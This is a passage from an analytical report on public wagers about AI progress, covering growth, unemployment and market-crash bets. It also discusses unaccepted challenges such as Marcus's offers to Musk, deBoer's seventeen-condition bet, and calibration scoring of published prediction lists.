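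The reader's point is serious, because Barnett doesn't need every country to allow rapid growth. A few large ones could raise world output by 30% if their own economies grew fast enough. Caplan also argued against a stronger claim than the one he bet on. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" when permits take a decade, but he will lose if it grows by 31%. He may well be right, since even 31% would be about ten times the usual rate, but his bet is riskier than his argument suggests.

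Both of Barnett's growth bets also require the loser to pay what the original stake would be worth if it had been invested in a fund tracking the S&P 500. Caplan explained that $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right. A bettor who put the stake in the fund in 2023 could also cover the debt by handing over that investment 20 years later, however high the market had gone.

Caplan's other growth bet is with Karnofsky. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but isn't sure whether the result will be very good or very bad. Karnofsky therefore wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he owes $1,000. He breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, or about 17%.

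Output would have to grow 7.2% a year to reach four times its 2024 level in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would reach only about 1.8 times that level. Karnofsky thinks his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Karnofsky can win his bet in two opposite ways, so a win would show only that something extreme had happened. He would win if AI made the world four times richer, even if his worries about a catastrophe were mistaken.

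Caplan judges this bet himself, as he does the exam bet, but here the terms don't let his opponent appeal. He wrote that he was "humbled" by Karnofsky's trust. The wording limits his advantage, because Karnofsky wins if it is merely plausible that output crossed one of the thresholds. Caplan has also promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes.

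The agreement is unusually explicit that the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody owes any money, but a substitute judge, with Tabarrok as the first choice, will still name a winner.

### The $300,000 bet

The largest sums are in a set of three bets from August 2026. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, American output per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year.

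| Betting on fast growth | Stake | Betting against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The odds are four to one in each case, so the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. Each person owes money only to their own opponent, so this report counts three agreed bets, one involving somebody on the roster. People often describe them as a single bet of $60,000 against $240,000.

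Moll, an economist, proposed the bet on X on 14 August, and MacAskill suggested terms the same day. They then closed two loopholes. Moll added the rule about the previous peak so that a recovery from a recession couldn't count as explosive growth. If output per head fell from 100 to 90 and then climbed to 110 within a year, it would have grown by 22% but would be only 10% above its old peak, so MacAskill wouldn't win. MacAskill specified that only humans count as heads, because if the government ever included AI systems in the population, the official figure could fall even as people became much richer.

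These changes took about a day, and each protects the person who suggested it. Two commentators who merely disagreed about growth would have had less reason to think of either change.

The test also favours Moll's side because it depends on the fastest year, not on total growth. If output per head grew by 14% every year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, and MacAskill would still lose. Karnofsky's bet would reward such steady growth if it happened worldwide, but it might not reward a short burst. If world output grew 30% in one year and 3% in each of the next 19, it would reach only about 2.3 times its starting level. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could therefore win one of these bets and lose another.

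Figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis will decide the result. The fast-growth side wins as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter, while the other side must wait for the last figures of 2033, due in early 2034. If reported growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute, but the parties haven't chosen one yet. All three bets are still open because there is no sign yet of growth close to 15%.

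The payments will rise with consumer prices, unlike those in Barnett's bets, which track the stock market. This matters because an extra dollar may be worth less to someone in a booming economy. Let w be the value to MacAskill of each dollar he is promised if he wins, compared with a dollar he has to pay if he loses. His break-even probability is then

1/(1 + 4w).

This is 20% if w is 1, and 33% if a dollar is worth half as much to him after explosive growth. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to human survival. He may doubt that a donation would do as much good after such a boom as it would today. If so, accepting these odds suggests more confidence than the 20% in the document.

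Moll has the same reason to adjust, since he would have to pay $40,000 only in a world where he could probably afford it more easily. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok said he didn't think either side was bluffing, though he would side with Moll.

The parties rejected escrow and described the bet as an honour commitment backed by reputation. Such an arrangement is normal for a $100 bet, but Ho could owe $200,000, far more than any loser owed in the settled cases.

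### Unemployment and a market crash

Grilo, who paid €10,000 in advance to bet against extinction, has also bet on US unemployment. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet made on 19 May 2025 with David Manheim, whom the forecasting firm Good Judgment recognises as one of its best forecasters. If the monthly US unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim therefore breaks even if the chance of unemployment averaging above 8% is one in three.

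The bet's terms don't mention AI, and a recession with any cause could decide the result, so Manheim could win even if AI had replaced hardly anyone. He was pessimistic because he expected AI to advance quickly and thought American economic policy made a recession more likely. He reasoned that if AI companies did well, they would probably displace workers, and if they did badly, the stock market might crash. Grilo treats the bet as one against short AI timelines. The count includes it because both men linked it to AI when explaining it.

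One reader, Thomas Kwa, doubted that AI could push unemployment so high by 2027. He thought that robots weren't advancing fast enough and that people who lost office jobs could find other work during a boom. Unemployment is therefore a poor test of AI progress, since capable AI could create jobs as well as destroy them.

Manheim said the odds were close to fair by his own estimate and that he had bet mainly to put his views on record. Another reader objected that people should bet only when they expect a clear profit. Otherwise they may accept bad odds just to have a bet, and the odds then reveal less about the disagreement. But Manheim's statement that the odds were close to fair suggests that his own estimate was near one in three. He also said the money would be worth more to him if he was right. That would put his w above 1 in the formula for MacAskill's bet, which would lower the probability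 he needed to justify the bet.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025) gives a rate of 4.6% for November 2025, the highest since September 2021. For Manheim to win, unemployment would have to rise well above that and stay there. If it began 2027 at 5% and climbed steadily, it would have to reach 11% by December for the year's average to be 8%. The bet is still open because 2027 hasn't started, but Grilo looks like the favourite.

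The open bet with the nearest deadline is between Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, who both belong to the effective altruism movement. Ellen wins $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026 and loses $5,000 if it doesn't, so he breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is about 17%.

In October the Hindustan Times still described the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic as a battle of trillion-dollar companies, so a general collapse before then is unlikely. But investors can keep valuations high even when revenue disappoints. With less than four weeks left, the count lists this bet as open because there is no comparison of current revenue with the agreed criteria.

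### Stakes, length and judges

In the table, the side that expects more from AI comes first. The table omits Hanson and Fox's bet because it has no deadline and is about the type of AI, not how much AI will achieve.

| Parties | Agreed | Stakes | First party breaks even at | Ends | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor | 2002 | $10,000 each | 50% | 2029 | Panel |
| Barnett and Sanders | 2023 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% | January 2043 | Output and energy figures |
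| Barnett and Caplan | July 2023 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% | January 2043 | Output figures |
| Brundage and Marcus | December 2024 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 | Panel |
| Besiroglu and Litt | March 2025 | Odds of 3 to 1 | 25% | March 2030 | Litt |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | About 2025 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | End of 2044 | Caplan |
| Manheim and Grilo | May 2025 | $1,000 against $2,000 | 33% | End of 2027 | Unemployment figures |
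| Abramovitch and Ellen | Unclear | $25,000 against $5,000 | 83% | End of 2026 | Agreed criteria |
| MacAskill and Moll | August 2026 | $10,000 against $40,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Output figures |
| Albanie and Ho | August 2026 | $25,000 against $100,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Output figures |
| Cohen and Ho | August 2026 | $25,000 against $100,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Output figures |

Stakes have grown, but unevenly. The open bets from 2023 have combined stakes of $7,500, and the one from 2024 has $22,000. Those from about 2025 total $9,000, not counting Litt's, and the three from August 2026 total $300,000. Ho put up two-thirds of the 2026 money. Without his two bets, the 2026 total would be $50,000, still the most for any year.

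A few people have become willing to risk large sums, but small bets remain common. Caplan's latest bet on extinction involved a payment of $250. Kapor and Kurzweil had already staked $20,000 between them in 2002, when the dollar bought considerably more.

The length of bets shows no clear trend. Long bets are overrepresented among open ones because short bets end sooner. A three-year bet from 2022, for example, would already have ended. When settled bets are included, those on specific AI abilities have mostly run for three to eight years, whether made in 2022 or 2025. Bets on growth tend to run longer, and Caplan's two last about 20 years each. MacAskill and Moll chose a little over seven years, so they are much more likely to learn the result while both are still interested.

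The choice of judge depends mainly on the subject. Official statistics can settle a bet on growth or unemployment without either side having to trust the other, but they measure AI only indirectly. Someone has to judge the quality of a screenplay or a mathematics paper. Litt and Caplan each judge a bet they are party to. Litt announced publicly that he expected to lose, which at least shows that he can recognise evidence against himself. Nothing comparable has tested Caplan's fairness in the Karnofsky bet, which has 18 years to run.

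Both parties to an open bet were willing to risk something on a claim and let other people check it. That counts in favour of the five roster figures, though Hanson, Caplan and Karnofsky may have to wait decades for a result. Their open bets don't yet show that any of them is a good forecaster, and the amounts promised don't show whether the losers will pay. Nobody on the fast-growth side of the growth bets can owe more than $25,000 before inflation, so a six-figure payment will come due only if that side wins.

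If nobody settles early, the first debt will come due after December 2026, when Ellen and Abramovitch's bet ends. In January 2028, either Grilo or Manheim has to make a donation, and Colbourn should repay Grilo.

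## Offers nobody took, and leading figures with no bet on record

Nobody accepted the largest bets offered on AI. In 2022 and again in 2024, Marcus challenged Musk to bet on a prediction, and other people raised the stakes to $500,000 the first time and $10 million the second. Musk doesn't appear to have answered either challenge.

Two people who agree on a bet both show that they will risk something. If nobody accepts the offer, only the person who made it has shown this, and even they may have been counting on a refusal.

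### Marcus's two challenges to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied with an open letter and a proposed bet of $100,000. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do these things:

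- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

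Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. Marcus reasoned that success at only one or two wouldn't justify calling the AI "general".

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's stake, and others brought the total to $500,000 within days. Mitchell, who is also on the roster, suggested using Long Bets. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager there, beside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined the term AGI in its current sense, said he was happy with Marcus's definition. Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building AGI, thought the tests would signify real progress, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

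Two people who wanted to build AGI had approved of the definition or the tests, and the bet had a venue. Marcus had invited Musk to get in touch and agree on the ground rules, so Musk could have asked for changes. A week after the letter, Marcus hadn't heard from Musk.

Two years later, Marcus added that a single system would have to pass all three tests. He thought this was obvious, because three separate systems wouldn't be general. But the original wording didn't require it, and the change made the bet harder for Musk to win. Marcus was free to amend an offer that nobody had accepted. If Musk had taken the bet in 2022, though, they might have argued over this requirement.

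If Musk had accepted, the bet would still be open, and he might well be winning. AI can probably convert proofs already. He would need two more successes among the film, novel, software and cooking tests, with about three years left. His silence in 2022 is therefore not a sign that the prediction was indefensible.

In 2024 Musk made a much bolder prediction, guessing that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably exist around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. *The Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's representatives about the offer and got no reply.

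Marcus would almost certainly have won. He took Musk to mean that AI could do any intellectual work that any human could, so a single counterexample would have been enough for Marcus to win. In July 2025, the best experimental models still failed to solve one of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Over the next five months, no AI came close to matching the most capable people in every field.

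Marcus and Musk might still have disagreed about what counts as intellectual work. Marcus listed fourteen tasks he doubted AI could do by the deadline, and seven of them need a body, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest, cleaning an unfamiliar house or looking after children. The others included writing legal briefs without inventing cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A careful opponent would have wanted to exclude the physical tasks, but Musk would probably have lost even without them.

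Musk had said "probably", which implies a chance above 50%, so he should have found even odds acceptable. But Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either, because the claim was almost certainly false. He also agreed with the 93% chance of a refusal shown on a prediction market that one of his readers had set up.

The expected cost of exaggerating one's confidence in a bet offer falls in proportion to the chance that the other side accepts. If each side stakes $1 million, the pot is $2 million, so exaggerating by 30 percentage points would cost $600,000 on average if acceptance were certain, but only $42,000 if the chance of acceptance were 7%. Marcus had no need to exaggerate here, but in general a huge offer to a celebrity is much weaker evidence of confidence than the sum suggests.

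The challenger can also benefit from a refusal. Marcus's 2022 letter had almost 10,000 views within a couple of hours, and news coverage followed. He and Wadhwa argued that Musk should either take the bet, if he believed his own claim, or admit that his predictions were "off-the-cuff hunches". The two wanted to hold influential people to what they say about AI, and an unanswered challenge can still do that.

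Musk had little financial reason to reply. $500,000 is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as 25 cents is of $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus acknowledged this, calling the sum "chump change" for him but real money for them. By accepting, he would also have risked giving his critics a story they could repeat for years, in return for a little good publicity if he won.

Although nobody took either offer, both contributed to a later bet. All ten tasks in Marcus's wager with Brundage come from them, four from the 2022 letter and six from the 2024 list.

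### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks enthusiasts exaggerate what AI will do, challenged Alexander to a $5,000 bet. A reader copied part of the challenge into a comment on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. DeBoer predicted that AI would "not meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years", and the winner would collect on 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics as the test because they are fairly objective. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his complaint that AGI has no scientific definition, so people can keep changing what counts as AGI.

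Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces deBoer's 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. A second play-money market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, lets traders bet on each condition separately. The table lists those prices, starting with the condition traders thought most likely to fail.

| Condition for a "normal" economy in February 2029 | Market's chance that it holds |
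|---|---|
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity growth has stayed within 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Real output is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
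| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 87% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
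| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |

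Each condition looks safe by itself, but there are many of them. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were all independent, the chance that all 17 held would be

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17.

Multiplying the actual prices in the table gives an even lower figure, about 8%. But in mid-February 2026, the market on the whole set gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning.

This is because the conditions aren't independent. Suppose the only danger were a single shock, with a 10% chance, that would break every condition. Each condition would then have a 90% chance of holding, and so would the whole set. The separate probabilities are therefore consistent with very different chances of deBoer winning, depending on how strongly the conditions are correlated. A commenter on the second market does the 17% calculation and rejects it for this reason.

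All the conditions together can't be more likely to hold than the least likely one, so the prices in the table limit deBoer's chance of winning to 71%. The market's 60% was close to that limit. Together, the two markets imply that deBoer loses in 40% of cases, and that in almost three-quarters of those (29 out of 40), an occupational category has lost half its jobs.

These figures are approximate because the two sets of prices may be from different times, and traders had little reason to lock up play money for three years to correct a price that was slightly too low. One trader thought every condition except the one about occupations had at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing. An account run by an AI model put deBoer's overall chance at 85 to 90%.

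The condition about occupations is also the least clear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which deBoer named as the source, publishes data on both broad and very detailed occupational groups. A trader pointed to interpreters and translators, a small occupation already vulnerable to AI. Kling warned that deBoer could lose because some minor category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In the LessWrong post *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

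A reader of deBoer's original post proposed counting only categories with at least a million jobs. Another asked how often any category had halved within three years in the past. That history matters to the bet because, with enough small categories, one may halve in an ordinary period, and deBoer would then owe $5,000 for something that had little to do with AI.

DeBoer had the opposite problem with the other conditions. In what appears to be his own comment under Kling's post, he explained that he had struggled to find thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break, since unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier. To protect himself, he set limits so wide that the economy could change enormously without his losing. Real output could grow by 10% a year for three years, or the stock market could triple, without exceeding them. Someone who correctly expected AI to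 produce an unprecedented boom might still owe him money.

The bet was also unattractive to Alexander at the market's price. DeBoer named a single sum, which suggests even odds. If Alexander had a 40% chance of winning, his expected gain in dollars would be

0.4 × 5,000 − 0.6 × 5,000 = −1,000.

At those odds, a fair bet would have required deBoer to stake $7,500 against Alexander's $5,000. Kling independently gave deBoer about a 60% chance too, although he expected many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six or eight years. Someone could therefore expect AI to transform the economy and still be right to refuse deBoer's offer.

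Alexander seems to have proposed a longer deadline. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises an interview in which deBoer said Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten. According to the summary, the bet remained unsettled. An episode summary at StationLM, apparently of the same interview, instead describes Alexander as having accepted.

Neither account is strong evidence. The TBPN summary reports only deBoer's side, and it wrongly attributes the 15% unemployment rate to the 2008 financial crisis instead of the pandemic. Without a public acceptance from Alexander, the offer counts as failed. The terms he wanted for the ten years are also unclear without his own words.

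DeBoer considered the longer deadline a retreat. He accused AI enthusiasts of making an extravagant claim and then defending a weaker one when challenged. He was partly criticizing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who according to deBoer had just predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. A person who believed that should be happy to bet on unemployment above 18% by 2029.

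But Alexander isn't responsible for Amodei's forecast. In an Astral Codex Ten discussion of job losses, a commenter calculated that losing 5% of jobs a year would remove about 40% in ten years. Removing half in ten years would require a yearly loss of 6.7%, or about 19% after three years. Even with a loss that large, unemployment could easily stay within deBoer's limit if some of those people found new work or stopped looking for it. The commenter also noted that the losses might come in bursts. So a ten-year counteroffer may reflect a consistent belief in slower change. To show that Alexander had retreated, deBoer would need an earlier statement in which Alexander predicted that much disruption by 2029.

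### The bets on AI 2027

The AI Futures Project provides the best available evidence on how many offers become bets. When it published its scenario in April 2025, it announced a "bets and bounties" programme. It invited bets on any forecast in the scenario and promised $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

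A few weeks after publishing the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project team wrote a follow-up post about reactions to it. They said they were working through many offers to bet and had officially confirmed two bets.

The first is with Diego Basch, who thinks AI won't reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The bet is for $100 at even odds. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge the result.

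The second bet is about forecasting skill. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that the new scenario would turn out to be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-regarded scenario of AI progress that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The judges, some combination of Zvi, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth, and the top three AI models at the time, will compare the two in April 2028.

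The published odds seem to be reversed. According to the post, the project wins $800 if the new scenario is at least as accurate and pays $100 if it isn't. On those terms, the project would break even with an 11% chance of winning (100/900). But the post's writer then complains that eight-to-one odds are "criminal" and amount to giving Kulveit money. That makes sense only if the project is risking $800 to win $100, in which case it would need an 89% chance of winning to break even. It is unclear which terms the two sides agreed to, and they would do well to clarify them before anyone has to pay.

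Both bets count as agreed and open, bringing the number of open bets to at least fourteen. Kokotajlo's project therefore acted on its invitation, though only for modest sums. It was willing to pay 25 times as much for a good alternative scenario as it staked against Basch.

There may have been a third bet. In February 2026, a reader of deBoer's post claimed to have bet with the AI Futures team "back when they were accepting them". In the main version, the reader wins unless American output grows by more than 20% a year on average over some five-year period. In a simpler version, the reader wins if growth stays below 28% every year. The reader set these thresholds by multiplying the largest historical growth rates by 1.5. Both versions would end in 2030. The count excludes this bet because there is no stake, named bettor or confirmation from the team on record.

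The comment also suggests that the programme had closed to new bets by then, although there seems to be no announcement of when it closed or how many bets the team eventually confirmed. The share of offers that became bets is therefore unknown. Two confirmed bets would be 10% of the total if there were 20 offers, and 2% if there were 100. Most offers probably left no public trace, because people could send them through a form on the website.

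The team said most offers depended on whether an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 or 2028. It found betting on this repeatedly boring and asked for bets on other questions, especially what would happen if such an explosion took place.

There is also a good financial reason to limit such bets. Suppose the project accepted fifty $100 bets at even odds on the same event. It would either win or lose $5,000. If the fifty bets were on independent events instead, most of the wins and losses would cancel out, and a typical result would be a gain or loss of about $700:

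100 × √50 ≈ 707.

Fifty bets on one event would also be no better a test of the team's forecasting ability than one bet. Someone who has already bet on a question can hardly be accused of avoiding it, even though the team asked its critics to bet and then became selective about which bets it would accept. Basch's wager covers only one milestone, though, so the accusation would have some force if the team had refused every bet on the wider intelligence explosion, and it is unclear whether it did.

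### Why people decline

The people who most prominently refused bets have said the least about why. Musk seems to have said nothing, and Alexander's objection to the three-year deadline comes from deBoer's account. Less famous participants in the same arguments gave most of the stated reasons.

Refusals over a bet's terms are the easiest to understand. A Manifold trader called deBoer's wager "self-contradictory" because the economy could change dramatically without breaking its conditions, while a narrow collapse in one occupation could decide the result. When somebody replied "so bet then", the trader refused, explaining that neither outcome would mean much. This is a legitimate reason to decline, even for somebody with a strong opinion about which side would win.

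A reader of deBoer's post predicted that any such bet would become "endless lawyering over definitions". That didn't happen with MacAskill and Moll, who closed the main loopholes in their bet in about a day, but they were betting on only one official statistic. DeBoer's bet has 17, and each needs a definition, a source and a rule for revisions. An objection to the terms is more convincing if the objector suggests better ones, as Alexander apparently did when he proposed ten years.

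Some people don't want to wait for a long-term bet to resolve. One trader in the market on deBoer's conditions said, "I don't do long-term bets", and then gave a useful analysis of employment forecasts.

Odds can prevent a bet even when two people disagree. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives an 85% chance that AI will write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases by the end of 2027, a task Marcus had doubted it could do by 2025. If Marcus still thinks it unlikely, both would expect to gain from an even-money bet. At the ten-to-one odds that Brundage accepted, Khoja would need to be 91% confident, and so should decline. Remmelt Ellen, who agreed to a bet with Abramovitch on an AI crash, has also looked for takers at one to seven. Assuming Ellen would stake the smaller sum, anyone who took the other side would need to be 87.5% sure of winning.

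Enforcement becomes a bigger concern as the stakes rise. One of deBoer's readers wrote "Good luck collecting", and thought British gentlemen's clubs had members record their bets in a book so that everyone in the club would know if somebody failed to pay. A bet made on a blog is also public, but the blog's readers can't expel someone for not paying, as a club could.

Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000 on extinction, but his only known takers are Grilo and Caplan, who each paid far less. A sceptic who accepted the full amount would be lending it to someone who thinks humanity may soon be extinct, without security or a contract that a court would be likely to enforce. Few people would lend on those terms, whatever they thought about AI.

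Legal problems are otherwise rare among the stated reasons. This may be because most bets are too small to go to court over, and bettors worried about gambling laws can use donations or conditional gifts.

A very rich person has nothing to gain from winning a bet, and for someone like Sumner, the economist who doesn't enjoy beating his friends, a small prize doesn't make up for the aggravation. One reader of deBoer's post wanted him and Alexander to agree on conditions and dates, because that would make their predictions clearer and allow others to test them, but didn't care whether either man staked any money.

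Another of deBoer's readers rejected the norm itself, calling it a custom borrowed from financial traders. The reader found it suspicious when someone who makes bets all day is suddenly afraid to make one, but thought it unfair to apply the same test to "normal people", who don't bet for a living and whose reluctance reveals much less. This is a good point about first-time bettors, but it wouldn't excuse someone like Caplan, who has bet on dozens of questions, if he refused a fair bet on something he had called obvious.

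Finally, a person may have no opinion about anything that will happen soon enough to bet on. People who followed Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano have disagreed over whether Yudkowsky was unwilling to bet. His defenders say he claims to know where AI development will end, not what will happen from year to year. If so, he has no advantage in a bet that ends in two or three years. This position is consistent, but it leaves him with little to say against a critic who makes better short-term forecasts.

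The reason someone gives for declining a bet may not be the real one, because people who doubt their own predictions would rather complain about the terms than admit it. The best check is to improve the offer and see whether they accept. If someone objects to the odds, the other side can change them, and if someone worries about payment, a third party can hold the stakes. A person who rejects every version starts to look evasive. None of the failed offers described here went through enough public rounds of negotiation for that test, and the challenges to Musk went no further than the first message.

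### Leading figures with no bet on record

Twelve of the twenty people on the roster have no agreed AI bet in the count. Musk received public offers and doesn't appear to have replied. Christiano was willing to state probabilities against Yudkowsky, but there is no evidence that they staked money. The other ten are Bostrom, Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark, LeCun, Mitchell, Brooks, Narayanan and Pinker.

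The count contains no offer or refusal for nine of those ten. The exception is Mitchell, who suggested a venue for Marcus's 2022 offer. This doesn't commit her to betting, but it suggests she has no objection in principle to people settling such arguments with bets. Brooks publishes dated predictions and scores them himself, which exposes him to embarrassment without requiring an opponent.

Hanson's only AI bet in the count is the one with Joshua Fox about copied brains. He has argued for more than three decades that people should be able to stake money on disputed questions, so his refusing a bet would be particularly interesting, but no refusal has turned up.

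These blanks are based on the best-known bets, registries and discussions, not on an exhaustive search of each person's talks, interviews and social media posts. Some of the ten have made thousands of public remarks, so a bet that Hinton made on stage or an offer that LeCun posted in a long argument on social media could easily be missing.

We can estimate roughly how much a blank shows. Let b be the probability that a person has made a public bet on AI, before we look, and s the probability that the count would include the bet if it existed. If the count has no bet for that person, the probability that they made one anyway is

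b(1 − s)/(1 − bs).

Eight of the twenty have a known bet, so this estimate assumes a 40% chance that any one of them has made one. If the count includes 80% of such bets, a person with no bet on record has about a 12% chance of having made one. If it includes only half, the chance is 25%. That implies that one to three of the ten people with nothing on record made a bet that the count missed. The inputs are guesses, but they show that a person with no bet on record may still have made one.

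For offers and refusals, which leave fewer traces than bets, the blanks are even weaker evidence.

The count has no public challenge to any of these ten people that includes a claim, a stake and a deadline, so their lack of recorded bets doesn't show that they refused to bet. Bettors mostly challenge people who already bet or who belong to the same online communities, and several of the ten are academics who rarely take part in those discussions. Musk was an obvious target because he is famous and gives dates. It is much harder to bet against someone who warns that AI may be dangerous but gives no date, or who doubts that it will soon match human intelligence but doesn't say what would prove them wrong.

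Until somebody asks, we know very little about whether Hinton or Pinker would bet on what they say about AI. A challenger could ask one of the ten for a probability and then propose a bet at suitable odds. A refusal would still have several possible innocent explanations, but it would put an answer on record.

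## Published prediction lists as a substitute for betting

People can also risk their reputations without betting against anyone, by publishing dated predictions and grading them later. Four of the twenty people on the roster have done this: Alexander, Brooks, Marcus and Kokotajlo. Only Alexander has kept a long list with a probability for every item, which is needed to measure calibration.

### How to score a list

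Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To test it, a forecaster assigns probabilities to many claims and later checks which came true. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability will have come true. Alexander converts every forecast below 50% into a forecast of the opposite, so a 10% chance that something happens counts as a 90% chance that it doesn't. This gives him fewer, larger groups of forecasts with the same probability.

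Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a coin is perfectly calibrated and tells us nothing. The *Brier score* also rewards people for committing themselves. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. The score is

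(0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04)/3 = 0.18.

Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecaster did better than that despite a bad miss on the 70% event.

The Brier score also penalises exaggeration, as a bet does. A forecaster who believes a probability p but states q expects to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is the penalty for misstating the belief. A pundit who believes 60% and says 90% adds 0.09 to the expected score, while overstating by five points adds only 0.0025. A bad score hurts the pundit only if somebody looks at it.

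### Who publishes lists, and how they did

The table covers the roster's main series and one by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who isn't on the roster.

| Forecaster | Period | Number of forecasts | How many are about AI | Result, by the forecaster's own marking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Yearly, 2014 to 2021 | 100 for 2020, 108 for 2021 | None on AI progress in those two years | Overconfident in 2020, slightly underconfident in 2021 | Apparently stopped |
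| Brooks | 2018 to 2050 | 43 events, some with several dates | 14 on robotics and AI, plus others on driverless cars | Marks each one separately, with no overall score | Continues in a new form |
| Marcus | Yearly, most recently for 2026 | 17 "high confidence" ones for 2025 | Nearly all | 16 of 17 correct | Continues |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 to 2027 | 15 numerical ones for 2025 | All | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | Continues |
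| Cotra | 2025 and 2026 | 11 for 2025, 19 for 2026 | All | Too high on benchmarks, much too low on revenue | 2026 list ends on 31 December |

Alexander forecast whatever interested him, from the price of Bitcoin to whether his friends would stay together. He said in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) that he wasn't claiming expertise, only testing how well he could judge his own knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* gives his results for 103 forecasts. Of the forecasts he rated 80% likely, 20 of 23 came true, but only 11 of the 22 he rated 60% likely did. If we treat his most confident group as 95% forecasts, his results give a Brier score of about 0.17.

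The results in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* give a worse score, about 0.22 for the 87 forecasts that Scott Alexander broke down by group. He attributed most of his mistakes to expecting COVID-19 lockdowns to end sooner and not foreseeing his trouble with the *New York Times*. Because most of the mistakes shared these two causes, the 87 forecasts were much less informative than 87 independent ones. A list about AI could have the same problem, because one unexpected breakthrough could make most of its forecasts wrong.

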